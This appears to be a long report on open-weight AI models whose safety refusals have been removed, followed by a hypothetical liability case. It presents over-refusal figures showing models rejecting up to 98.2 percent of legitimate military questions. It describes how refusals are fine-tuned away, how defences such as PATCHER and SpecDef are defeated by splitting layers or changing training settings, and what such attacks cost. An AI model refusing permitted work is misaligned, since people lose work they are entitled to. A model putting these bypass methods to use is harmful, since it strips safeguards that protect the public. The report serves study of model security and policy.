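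The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. Then they trained it on biology problems with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking challenges. Its biology scores rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused. In outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the altered model scored about 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

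The hacking training barely helped. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed because it managed its time poorly and gave up too early. Without hints, neither it nor OpenAI's more capable o3 completed any of the simulated attacks on a network.

OpenAI defines a "High" level of biological risk as giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers judged the altered model to be below that level.

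The study is good evidence about one model in 2025, but its limitations could bias the results in either direction. Wallace and colleagues didn't give rival models the same harmful training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss-120b added. They also trained on fairly small sets of examples and may have missed abilities that a better-equipped attacker would find. They warned developers to consider the total risk as well as the risk added by each new model.

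### Documented incidents

Tests measure what altered models could do, but records of how people have used them are much more limited, and some are better confirmed than others.

The best evidence of actual criminal use is the research, cited in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, on malicious services that run on uncensored models. This research proves that criminals use such models, but it does not identify particular victims or show how many would have escaped harm if the services had used ordinary models.

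Other accounts rest on what users say about themselves. Michigan Public reports that someone in a chat room for supporters of Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to work out what explosives would destroy Trump Tower. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, found the message. Nobody has confirmed that the person used an altered model or got a correct answer. Several people on X said they had made pornography with abliterated models, which may be lawful depending on what it shows. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted to make scam calls asked how to get around a model's refusals, and another recommended Weidmann's tool. The exchange does not establish that a scam took place.

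No court has tested the claim against Stability AI that an app built on its image tools produced abuse images of three girls.

Some of the worst recorded cases may have involved unaltered models. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people got practical help from AI, linked to more than 70 deaths. These cases involved at least 11 AI tools, and the total doesn't separate altered models from ordinary chatbots. Michigan Public reports that people have also planned mass violence using popular chatbots that still had their safeguards. The Storm-2139 group allegedly made its images on Microsoft's servers, and the criminals linked to ShinyHunters used Claude.

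Misuse of hosted models is far more likely to become public, because a company can read what its customers ask, investigate and publish a report. The public record therefore doesn't establish that hosted models do more harm. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that people can run downloaded copies on private systems beyond monitoring. These copies don't need an internet connection, and nobody else keeps a record of their use. Police might find an altered model on a suspect's laptop, but only after something else had led them to the suspect.

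Many people expected GLM-5.3 to cause serious attacks. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, observed that as of October 6, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. It is some evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but little evidence about smaller attacks or the longer term, because victims can take months to discover a break-in and may never learn which model wrote the code.

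### Lawful uses

Nobody knows what share of altered models people use lawfully, for the same reason that nobody knows how much crime these models assist. There is better evidence that refusals hinder some legitimate work.

The clearest measurements come from the military. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on legitimate questions that a soldier might ask about violence, terrorism or weapons. Veterans of the US Army and special forces wrote the questions. The most restrictive model rejected 98.2 percent of them. Removing the refusals from a small OpenAI model already adapted for military use raised the share of questions it answered by 66.5 percentage points.

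A refusal can also reflect one government's rules. Sokhansanj's unsafe prompts included some that Chinese regulators would object to but that people elsewhere may lawfully ask. A model that answers more of these after alteration is less censored but not necessarily more dangerous, so part of the rise in compliance from 18.8 to 74.1 percent does not measure harm. However, compliance with requests for things like phishing scripts also rose, from almost nothing to over 75 percent.

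The military example supports letting organisations alter models for their own use. It less strongly supports publishing the altered models, since an army can remove a model's safeguards privately and control who uses it.

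## Whether safeguards inside an open-weight model survive tampering

The models that Alice altered answered nearly every dangerous prompt. Researchers have spent several years looking for safeguards that would survive such changes. So far, determined testers have got past nearly every safeguard that teaches a finished model to refuse or forget. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data has held up better, though only for some kinds of danger.

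### Why refusals come off so easily

Refusal training mostly changes how a model responds, so a model that declines to discuss nerve agents may still have the chemistry in its weights. *Deep Ignorance* quotes a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model keeps. Further fine-tuning on just a few examples of a related task revives a hidden ability. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude from later research that an ability is extremely hard to remove once a model has acquired it.

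Researchers measure a safeguard's resistance to tampering partly by the number of training steps needed to remove it. In each step, the model processes a small batch of examples and the training procedure slightly adjusts its weights. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small chat model that initially gave no answer to harmful questions. Within ten steps, more than 70 percent of its answers to such questions were harmful.

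Developers have also tried to erase dangerous knowledge after training, a process called unlearning. A related method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal calculations when a dangerous subject comes up. It can work well until someone fine-tunes the model, even for an innocent purpose. *Deep Ignorance* reports that fine-tuning such a model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to dangerous biology quickly disabled the protection.

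### Training against a simulated attacker

Tamper-resistant training tries to produce a model that stays safe even after somebody has fine-tuned it to misbehave. The developer plays the attacker during training and corrects the model for what the attack does to it. The aim is to find a set of weights, θ, that solves this problem:

minimise H(A(θ)), while keeping U(θ) ≥ u

A(θ) is the set of weights an attacker gets by fine-tuning θ. H is the share of harmful requests that the attacked model answers, U is the original model's score on ordinary tasks, and u is the lowest score the developer will accept. The problem has two levels because the developer must choose θ while allowing for how the attacker will change it. Without the condition on U, the developer could solve the problem by publishing a model too damaged to be useful.

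The developer can't calculate A(θ) exactly, because the attacker chooses the training data, and how long to train, after the release. The developer has to simulate an attack and hope that real ones are similar. This takes a lot of computation, because the same attack would produce a slightly different result after each adjustment to the weights, so strictly speaking the simulation has to start again every time. TAR, a method that Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024, does run a fresh attack for every adjustment, which soon requires too much computation to be practical if the attacks are long.

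*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), by researchers mostly at Tsinghua University, proposes a cheaper method called PATCHER. One round works like this:

1. The developer copies the current model and fine-tunes the copy on harmful questions and answers for 300 steps.
2. The developer subtracts the current model's weights from the attacked copy's. The result, the attack vector, records how far the attack moved each weight and in which direction.
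3. The developer goes back to the unattacked model and trains it on safe answers for 1,000 steps. Each step takes account of two versions, the model as it stands and the model with the attack vector added, and adjusts the weights so that both answer more safely.
4. The resulting model goes into the next round, where it faces a new attack.

If an attack moves one weight from 0.50 to 0.53, the attack vector for that weight is 0.03. When the defence later shifts the weight to 0.48, training also tests the model with that weight at 0.51. Doing this across all the weights pushes the model towards settings where a similar attack makes less difference. If θ is the model's weights, δ is the attack vector and L measures how far the model is from giving the safe answers, each training step tries to reduce ½L(θ + δ) + ½L(θ). The second term keeps the unattacked model safe too. When the researchers left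 it out, the model sometimes became incoherent.

PATCHER saves most of its computing by reusing each attack vector for 1,000 defence steps. Its 15 rounds take 4,500 attack steps in total, whereas running a fresh 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defence steps would take 4.5 million. However, each vector becomes outdated as the model changes. In one standard test, the attacked model answered 18.2 percent of harmful prompts when the researchers kept each vector for 1,000 steps, and 8.8 percent when they replaced it every 200.

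PATCHER's 18.2 percent is still a large improvement on ordinary refusal training. The researchers attacked a model with 1.5 billion weights by fine-tuning it for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 school maths problems. After the attack, the model answered 56 percent of the harmful prompts if it had ordinary training and 91.2 percent if it had been trained with TAR. PATCHER also left the model able to learn the maths, which is important for owners who want to fine-tune a model for lawful work.

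However, the harmful examples in that attack came from the same collection as the ones PATCHER had trained against. With examples from a different collection, the protected model answered 71.4 percent of the prompts and the ordinary one 76.1 percent, so most of the protection was lost. The protection also weakened when the attack used more examples, and a real attacker can choose both the source and the number of examples.

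Training against simulated attacks of 50 steps gave little protection. Training against attacks of 300 steps gave much more, but the gains tailed off beyond that. The researchers' mathematical analysis suggests why length matters. They prove a limit on how far the training signal can stray from the ideal one, and this limit loosens as the gap between the simulated attack and the real one grows. The developer has to choose a length before release, but an attacker who fails after 2,000 steps can keep going.

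### Making relearning slow

Another group of defences tries to make harmful fine-tuning take impractically long. Fine-tuning is like walking down into a valley, where the height of the ground represents the model's error on the attacker's examples. At each step, the training procedure measures the local slope and moves the weights downhill. It can take long steps in a broad valley, but in a narrow, sharply curved one, a long step overshoots and lands higher up the opposite side.

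Rosati and colleagues use this to build a theory of how such defences work. If L is the sharpest curvature of the training loss, the largest stable training step is about 1/L. In the worst case, the number of steps needed grows with L², so doubling the curvature can quadruple it. Under the most favourable conditions, it still grows with the square root of L. A developer who could raise L without changing the model's answers could therefore obstruct fine-tuning.

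Researchers built a method, SpecDef, that makes a model hard to fine-tune. A language model processes text through a series of calculations called layers. SpecDef multiplies some of the values in a few layers by an enormous factor, such as 10,000, and adds an extra layer next to each one that divides by the same factor. The model's answers stay the same, but small changes to its values can now alter them drastically. Applying the method to ten layers of OpenAI's smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, took less than 15 seconds. In the team's tests, with a large enough factor, ordinary fine-tuning broke the protected models before they could learn anything harmful, whatever step size the testers chose.

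Someone who knows about the extra layers can merge them back into their neighbours. Rosati and colleagues prove that hiding the layers better wouldn't make the method secure, because an attacker can add more layers and divide the enormous factor among them. If the largest value in the model is M, splitting every layer into k parts reduces it to the k-th root of M. A factor of a million split three ways becomes 100 in each part, which is small enough for fine-tuning to work again.

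The computation an attacker needs grows much more slowly than the defender's factor. In an experiment on a single protected layer, adding two layers defeated a factor of a million, and adding three defeated a factor of a billion. Attacks take more computation when every layer is protected. For a small model protected this way, the attacker had to enlarge it to between four and ten times its size, depending on the factor, and each training step then took up to 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. The extra computation might deter a hobbyist with one graphics card, but not an organised group.

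The proof covers a broad class of defences that work by slowing fine-tuning, under standard assumptions about how the model is built, so it also applies to improved versions of SpecDef. Rosati and colleagues still see a use for such methods in preventing accidents. If a clinic fine-tuned a protected model, the training would fail, so the clinic would not unknowingly publish a model with weaker refusals. But SpecDef obstructs all fine-tuning, including fine-tuning for the clinic's note-taking, which removes much of the reason to download the model. For security against deliberate attackers, the team suggests exploring encryption and hardware locks instead.

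### How the defences fare in TamperBench

Later tests have broken several published defences, including some that had withstood thousands of training steps in their developers' own tests. Developers often test only a few kinds of attack with fixed settings, while a real attacker keeps changing the settings until something works. When Rosati and colleagues varied only the size of each training step, all ten earlier defences against relearning that they tested eventually failed.

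*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) aimed to test models and defences on equal terms. The researchers subjected 21 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights each, to nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models already had extra defences added by other researchers. Two kinds of tampering used harmless training data, to imitate an owner who weakens a safeguard by accident. Six used harmful examples, and one disturbed the model's internal calculations while it was running. The researchers tried 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack.

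They scored the answers to harmful questions with StrongREJECT, a 0-to-1 measure based on whether an answer complies, how specific it is and how convincing it sounds. They also tested each model's general knowledge and reasoning, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its original score on that test. Otherwise a badly damaged model could look dangerous because it no longer refused anything. One attack run without this limit cut Qwen3-8B's score on the general test from 59 to 18 percent.

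Every model had at least one serious weakness. The most effective attack on each produced a harmfulness score above 0.74, and the scores for undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights were 0.86 to 0.90. The developers' own safety training made no consistent difference. It made Qwen3 models slightly harder to tamper with but Llama 3 models easier, apparently because the fully trained Llama 3 versions gave better answers once they complied. Size didn't help either, as a Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93 in a smaller test.

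Hossain and colleagues then applied seven published defences to each of three models. None held against the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful:

- TAR did best, but only on one model. There it reduced the average score after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79, and on the other two it had no effect.
- Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left that average within 0.04 of the undefended score on the two models for which the team gives this comparison.
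- CTRL and T-Vaccine ruined the Llama models, whose general scores fell from around 40 percent to between 7 and 9 percent. Harmfulness after an attack was still at least 0.70.

The team separately tested the protected version of Llama 3 that TAR's inventors had released. The protection lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, but the model's general score was only about 18 percent before any attack, compared with 45 percent for the undefended model. A developer offering this model as a safer design would have to persuade customers to accept a much worse product.

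Some defences did better against a mild attack that used 2 percent harmful data and at most 64 training steps. After the team tuned Booster's settings, it reduced one model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. This is encouraging for an owner whose training data contains a few bad examples, but it is weak evidence that Booster can prevent deliberate removal of safeguards, since the same protected model failed against the full-strength attack.

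TamperBench came out before PATCHER, so nobody has yet tested PATCHER on it. PATCHER performed much worse against unfamiliar data, which is a reason to expect a worse result on TamperBench than in its original tests. TamperBench also didn't test models that lack dangerous knowledge in the first place.

### Leaving the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* (Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, August 2025) is the most thorough test of that approach. The team trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological weapons. The models were otherwise nearly identical, so the researchers could isolate the effect of the filtering.

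In the filter's first stage, a simple program searched every training document for 6,178 scientific terms that a language model had picked out from about 15,000 papers on risky biology. About 92 percent of the documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept without further review. In the second stage, a small classifier selected which of the rest to remove. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document containing two or more of the terms.

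The list caught 98 percent of the relevant documents in tests, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. Even so, the models' average score on general tests barely changed. The two-stage filter took about a day and a half to run on 80 data-centre chips, which added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

The team tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Many could be guessed, and always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent. The team therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43 percent and the filtered ones about 34 or 35, compared with 25 for random guessing. In a harder format, where the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, filtering lowered the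 score from 36 percent to 24, or about chance.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects, more than in any comparable study that they knew of. The models still showed substantial resistance at the end, whereas safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back, so a clinic that did this couldn't restore it by accident.

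Someone can get around filtering by giving the model the missing facts. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant summary before answering. A chatbot connected to a search engine could fill the gaps in the same way. Adding circuit breaking helped the models resist supplied text, but no combination of defences survived an attacker who also fine-tuned the model.

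How much this matters depends on what the attacker can find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for a dangerous paper could read it without the chatbot's help. But a capable model can explain a difficult paper, correct a beginner's mistakes and combine several sources, so a model that lacks the facts may still help someone who has them to do harm.

Filtering whole documents can also miss knowledge mentioned briefly in documents about other subjects. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some French from stray sentences in English web pages. They therefore removed individual tokens and kept the rest of each document. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights.

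The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text so poorly that an unfiltered model could match it with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When whole documents were filtered instead, an unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, which suggests that filtering may work better on the large models people worry about most. This is a projection, since the largest open-weight models are hundreds of times bigger than the ones tested.

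### What the resistance costs an attacker

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. At roughly six operations per weight per token, fine-tuning their model of 6.86 billion weights on 305 million tokens takes about 1.26 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Each of the team's chips performed about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training. At that rate, one chip would finish the job in a little over six hours. But the software repeated some calculations to save memory, which increased the number of operations by about a third and raises the estimate to about nine hours. The actual attack was less efficient and took about 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours.

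Anthropic's bill for stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3 works out to about $2 per chip-hour. At that price, the attack on the filtered model would have cost roughly $70. Training that model took about 15,600 chip-hours, over 400 times as many as the attack. The same amount of fine-tuning on a model with 100 billion weights would cost around $1,000.

These figures are minimums because the filtered models were still resisting tampering when the test ended. But an attacker who needed a hundred times as much fine-tuning on the smaller model would pay only $7,000. The cost of computing power is therefore a weak barrier to anyone with a modest budget and some skill.

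Finding the right training data may be much harder. The set of papers and questions that O'Brien and colleagues used cost its creators more than $200,000, and they had deliberately kept it fairly harmless, but an attacker would need accurate text about how to make a real weapon. Someone who could collect that material and tell good instructions from bad ones would already know much of what they wanted the model to teach them.

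Other experiments support the idea that data matters more than computing power. Rosati and colleagues attacked one of the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models by training it on about 1,000 questions from the same benchmark they used to test it. After about 126 steps, it scored above 60 percent on questions they had held back, although it had resisted 10,000 steps before. The result may overstate how much biology the model learned, since training on exam questions also teaches exam tricks. Filtering still lasted longer than the other defences tested, which failed after 20 to 66 steps, but most of those protected a different and stronger model.

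*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer failure. Protein language models learn patterns in the sequences that make up proteins, much as chatbots learn patterns in text. The researchers trained some without viral proteins, then restored the missing ability by fine-tuning at every model size they tried. The case that needed the most computation, a model with 3 billion weights, took between 1.4 and 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, slightly more than the attack the filtered chatbot withstood.

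Recovery became more expensive as the models grew, and it made them worse at handling other proteins. But public databases hold many viral protein sequences, so an attacker could easily find the missing data. Filtering appears to protect best when the information is hard to collect again.

### Refusals, missing knowledge and general abilities

Refusals are the easiest safeguard to remove. They are still worth having because they stop people who use the model unmodified, and better training may help them survive an owner's careless fine-tuning. But on present evidence, a court could not reasonably expect a developer who publishes weights to make refusals permanent.

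Asking whether a developer filtered the training data would be more reasonable, at least for specialised knowledge such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. That knowledge comes from a small share of the training text, which uses distinctive vocabulary, so a filter can find most of it without removing much else. A model that wasn't trained on the details of a laboratory technique can't easily infer them from other text. Filtering has to happen before training, though, so a developer can't add it to a finished model. The experiments also used small models, so developers of much larger ones would have to test whether filtering protects those too.

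Filtering training data protects much less against harms that need no specialised facts, because almost any fluent model can write an insult or a scam email. O'Brien and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had trained on text without toxic and harmful material. It was only slightly harder to fine-tune into misbehaving than an unfiltered model, and much easier to mislead with examples of bad answers in the prompt. Images are a mixed case. Stable Diffusion 2 was trained on less sexual material than its predecessors, but people who want to retrain an image generator can easily find more.

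Programming is the hardest case, because the dangerous skills are mostly the same as the ordinary ones. Repairing a flaw in a browser and exploiting it both require knowing how the browser manages memory and how to read unfamiliar code. A developer could filter malicious software out of the training data, but a good programming model could probably still write much of it from what it learned in manuals, bug reports and ordinary code. Filtering those out too would ruin the model for the programmers who download it.

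Hacking also depends on general abilities, such as the persistence and time management that gpt-oss-120b lacked in OpenAI's tests. A developer who improves these abilities so that the model can finish a long accounting task also makes it better at hacking. No filter can separate the two uses, so the developer's main safeguard for such abilities is the decision whether to publish the weights.

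## Who would pay when an altered assistant causes injury

In a hypothetical case, a man has a kitchen voice assistant that runs its AI model on the device itself. He is tired of its refusals and warnings, so he replaces the model with an altered one downloaded from a public site. A few weeks later, a guest asks the assistant how to clear a blocked sink. It tells her to combine two cleaning products, and the fumes permanently damage her lungs. A jury values her losses at $1,000,000 and finds that she was not at fault.

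A person injured by an altered assistant could sue its owner, the person who published the altered model, the site that hosted it, the developer of the original model or the maker of the device. Most of these claims would be for negligence, which Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes as the only kind of injury liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law.

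### Proving that the alteration mattered

An injured guest first has to prove what the assistant told her. A company that hosts a model can keep a record of each conversation, but a device in someone's kitchen may keep none. Ramakrishnan points out that this difficulty of proof gives developers a bad incentive. Publishing a model's weights is riskier, but it also makes it harder for victims to prove that that particular model was involved, so a lawsuit is less likely to succeed.

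She also has to show that the alteration caused the dangerous answer. If she can get the device, an expert can put the same question to both versions of the model many times. Suppose the altered model recommends the dangerous mixture in 60 of 100 trials and the original does so in 2. The alteration accounts for 58 of every 60 bad answers, or about 97 percent, and a civil court requires only a probability above 50 percent. If the original recommends the mixture in 40 trials, the alteration accounts for only 20 of the 60, and her claim against the people responsible for the alteration would probably fail. She would do better to argue that the original model was already dangerous.

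Courts sometimes relax this requirement. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which Guido Calabresi, by then a federal judge, held that if conduct is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. This could help the guest if the test results were close or the device no longer worked.

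### The owner and the publisher

The owner is the easiest defendant to find. He owed reasonable care to people he invited into his home, and he installed a model that its download page described as uncensored. He could have run it on his own laptop, or told his guest that the assistant no longer gave safety warnings. He might say that he only wanted help with a crime novel and didn't expect a question about drains, but visitors ask a kitchen assistant all sorts of things. He also deployed the assistant, and Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, says in GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* that liability generally falls on whoever deploys the technology.

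The publisher removed the model's refusals and offered it to strangers, so an injury in a stranger's home was foreseeable. The publisher could have tested the model on household safety questions before uploading it. The publisher would blame the owner for installing the model where visitors would use it. A disclaimer on the download page might weaken a claim by the owner, but the guest never saw or agreed to it.

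Scholars disagree about whether giving a model away should reduce the publisher's liability. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, compares special treatment for open-source AI to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that excused charities from paying for harm they caused. Choi would require ordinary care from people who release models for free. Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, would exempt non-commercial, fully open-source systems to encourage their development, while accepting that openness may increase misuse.

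Wu's exemption is easier to defend for a university that publishes a carefully tested model than for someone whose only contribution was removing the safeguards. A negligence rule can treat the two differently because it depends on how carefully each behaved. It is also milder than strict liability, which Ramakrishnan thinks would be too harsh on a hobbyist who builds someone else's free model into an app.

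None of this helps if the guest can't identify the publisher. She can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the host to hand over its account records, but those may lead only to a disposable email address.

### Whether Section 230 protects the host

The host would first rely on Section 230, which protects websites from most claims over what their users upload. AOL used it to escape liability for defamatory posts in 1997, and Facebook used it to defeat a terrorism-related lawsuit in 2020 (Fortune, 2025).

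The guest could answer that no user wrote the advice that injured her. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, told Fortune that Congress meant Section 230 to cover the words of users, not anything "the platforms themselves generate". But this host only stored a file that somebody else had uploaded, and the model generated the advice while running in the owner's kitchen. A site that also runs models for visitors on its own servers would have a weaker defence. American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* describes the law as unclear when a platform's own tool creates the content.

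Another approach is to treat the host as a distributor of a defective product. In *Bolger v. Amazon.com* (2020), a California appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect Amazon from a product liability claim over a laptop battery that another company had sold through its site. A second California decision, *Loomis v. Amazon.com* (2021), gives three reasons for extending strict liability to a company in the chain of distribution:

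1. The company can help make the product safe or put pressure on the manufacturer.
2. It may be the only company in the chain that the injured person can reach.
3. It can spread the cost of compensation among the companies in the chain.

The first reason partly fits this case, since a host can test popular files or restrict access to them. Georgetown Law Technology Review's *Why Section 230 reformers should start paying attention to social code platforms* describes how Hugging Face restricted a model in 2022 after its creator had used it to post 30,000 comments imitating racist and misogynistic posts. The second reason fits well, because the publisher is anonymous. The third hardly fits, because an anonymous volunteer who charges nothing can't share the cost.

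The comparison with Amazon is also weak because a battery is a physical object, while a model file is information that another person provided, which Section 230 covers. The host would therefore probably win. If a court let the claim proceed, the guest would still have to show that the host was careless, for example by ignoring complaints about this model. The calculations below assume she succeeds and assign the host 10 percent of the fault.

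### The model developer and the device maker

The developer published a model with working refusals, and two other people removed them and installed the result. Ramakrishnan discusses a similar example in which a university carelessly fine-tunes a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases and a patient gets a wrong diagnosis. The university may be liable, but he sees no good reason to hold the developer strictly liable unless the developer had grounds to suspect that the university would be careless. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses and modifications that its developer cannot foresee them all or easily insure against them.

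He also rejects the opposite view, which he attributes to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, that liability should arise only from particular applications and never from the underlying models. A developer could still be negligent, for example by failing to warn of a known danger. Jess Miers, a legal scholar, told Reason that it is "hard to justify holding companies liable" when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards. In the invented case, the jury accepts that argument and assigns the developer no fault.

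Some people would put that result into law. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting participating developers from injury lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. A narrower version would cover only incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million in property damage. If the protection extended to altered models, even the narrower version would easily cover an injury like the guest's.

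The device maker would argue that the injury came from a replacement part it didn't make. *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012) supports this argument. The California Supreme Court refused to hold manufacturers of valves and pumps for warships liable for asbestos in parts that other companies had supplied. The court doubted that a manufacturer could insure against the "unknowable risks and hazards" of every product people might use with its own.

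The maker's liability depends partly on how the owner installed a different model. If the owner had to break a digital lock, the maker could probably rely on the modification defence. If the device had a menu for loading other models and gave no warning about them, the maker encouraged the change, and a jury could reasonably assign it some of the fault.

### Dividing the million dollars

Suppose the jury assigns 50 percent of the fault to the owner, 20 percent to the publisher, 10 percent to the host and 20 percent to the device maker. The owner can pay only $100,000, and nobody can find the publisher. The host and the maker can pay whatever they owe.

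Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the guest can collect the whole amount from any liable defendant, so defendants with money cover the shares of those who can't pay. The table also shows what happens if the modification defence releases the maker, or if Section 230 also protects the host, and the court divides their shares proportionally among the remaining parties.

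| Rule | Owner pays | Publisher pays | Host pays | Device maker pays | Guest receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its share | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| Solvent parties cover the rest | $100,000 | $0 | $300,000 | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Maker released, each pays only its share | $100,000 | $0 | $125,000 | $0 | $225,000 |
| Maker released, solvent parties cover the rest | $100,000 | $0 | $900,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
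| Maker and host both released | $100,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |

In the third row, the remaining parties had 80 percent of the fault between them. The host's 10 percent becomes 10/80, or 12.5 percent, so it pays $125,000. The owner's share rises to 62.5 percent, but the guest collects no more from the owner, who has no money left.

The rule depends on the state. According to White and Williams' *Joint and Several Liability By State*, Alaska and Arizona use several liability, so the guest would receive $400,000 there. In Alabama, which uses joint and several liability, she would receive everything. The American Law Institute sets out five systems, including three that combine these approaches:

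- The court can divide an uncollectable share among the other parties. White and Williams report that Connecticut does this in negligence cases, which here would leave the host and maker covering the missing money.
- A defendant may have to cover for others only if its own fault reaches a threshold. In Texas, the American Tort Reform Association puts this at 50 percent. The host and maker are well below it, so the guest would receive $400,000. The only defendant near the threshold is the owner, who can't pay even his own share.
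- The rule can depend on the type of loss. California makes defendants cover one another's shares of economic losses, such as medical bills, but not of pain and suffering. If $600,000 of the guest's losses were economic, she could receive up to $820,000.

The American Tort Reform Association considers joint and several liability unfair because a defendant with 5 percent of the fault may have to pay the entire award. The host in the fourth row has a similar complaint, since it was 10 percent at fault and pays $900,000. But under several liability, the guest, who was not at fault, bears the $600,000 that the owner and publisher can't or won't pay.

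A defendant who pays more than its share can usually seek contribution, meaning reimbursement from the other defendants. This is little help against an anonymous publisher or an owner who has run out of money, but it matters between the host and the maker. FindLaw says courts usually divide such costs either equally or according to fault. The table divides the remaining $900,000 by fault, so the maker pays twice as much as the host. If the costs were divided equally, each would pay $450,000.

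### The cheapest way to avoid the injury

The dispute over who should pay partly reflects different ideas about what liability is for. Calabresi would hold the "cheapest cost avoider" liable, meaning whoever could most easily have prevented the accident. The Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* gives the example of a factory whose pollution makes a nearby house unpleasant to live in. The factory should pay if it can control the pollution for less than it would cost the household to move.

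The owner could easily have prevented the guest's injury by leaving the original model in place. *Principles for product liability with application to AI* also distinguishes careless users from malicious ones. A maker can often protect thousands of careless users cheaply with one design change, but stopping people who keep looking for ways around it is expensive. The owner falls between the two, because he installed the altered model deliberately but didn't mean to hurt anyone. A maker could cheaply add a warning for people like him, but it couldn't cheaply build a device that nobody could alter.

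Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, objects that Calabresi's test often puts the blame on the person nearest the accident. A doctor who uses an AI tool, for example, may look like the cheapest cost avoider but have little control over its risks. Segal would put liability on whoever can best observe and manage those risks across all users. This works well for a hosted chatbot, because one company trains it and monitors its use. Nobody is in that position with an altered open-weight model, because the developer chose the training data but can't monitor the copies. The owner also had more control than Segal's doctor, because he chose the altered model.

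In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue looks for the cheapest cost avoider whom liability can deter. He doubts that liability can deter consumers, partly because health insurers don't charge people more for using risky AI products. He would make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries from AI, whether or not they were careless, provided that insurers can cover the remaining risk. That would help the guest if insurers were willing to cover a model from an anonymous publisher.

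### Defendants who cannot pay

Someone who can't pay a judgment in full has less reason to prevent the injury. In an example from Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), a person with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as if it cost only $30,000, because the court can't collect more.

Suppose the altered assistant has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing the guest's $1 million injury. The expected harm is $1,000 a year, but the owner can lose only $100,000, so his expected cost is $100 a year. If the altered model is worth $300 a year to him, he will keep using it even though the expected harm is greater than the benefit.

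Shavell also shows why negligence can work better than strict liability for people with little money. Suppose a precaution costs the owner $60 a year and halves the risk, which saves other people $500 in expected harm. Because he has little money, his expected payments without the precaution are only $100. Under strict liability, the precaution would save him $50, so he wouldn't take it. Under negligence, taking reasonable care frees him from liability, so he would save the full $100 and take the precaution.

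Ramakrishnan applies the same reasoning to AI developers. A company worth less than a trillion dollars loses everything whether its model causes one trillion dollars of damage or five. Under strict liability, it therefore has little financial reason to choose the safer release, but under a negligence rule it might avoid liability by being careful.

The publisher may never be found. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, distinguishes defendants who never come to court from those who cannot pay. If the publisher has a 5 percent chance of being found, a $200,000 share has an expected cost of $10,000. A court could in principle restore the deterrent by multiplying the damages by 20, but few hobbyists could pay $4 million. Larger awards would not deter the owner, who can't pay the existing one.

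### Paying in proportion to control

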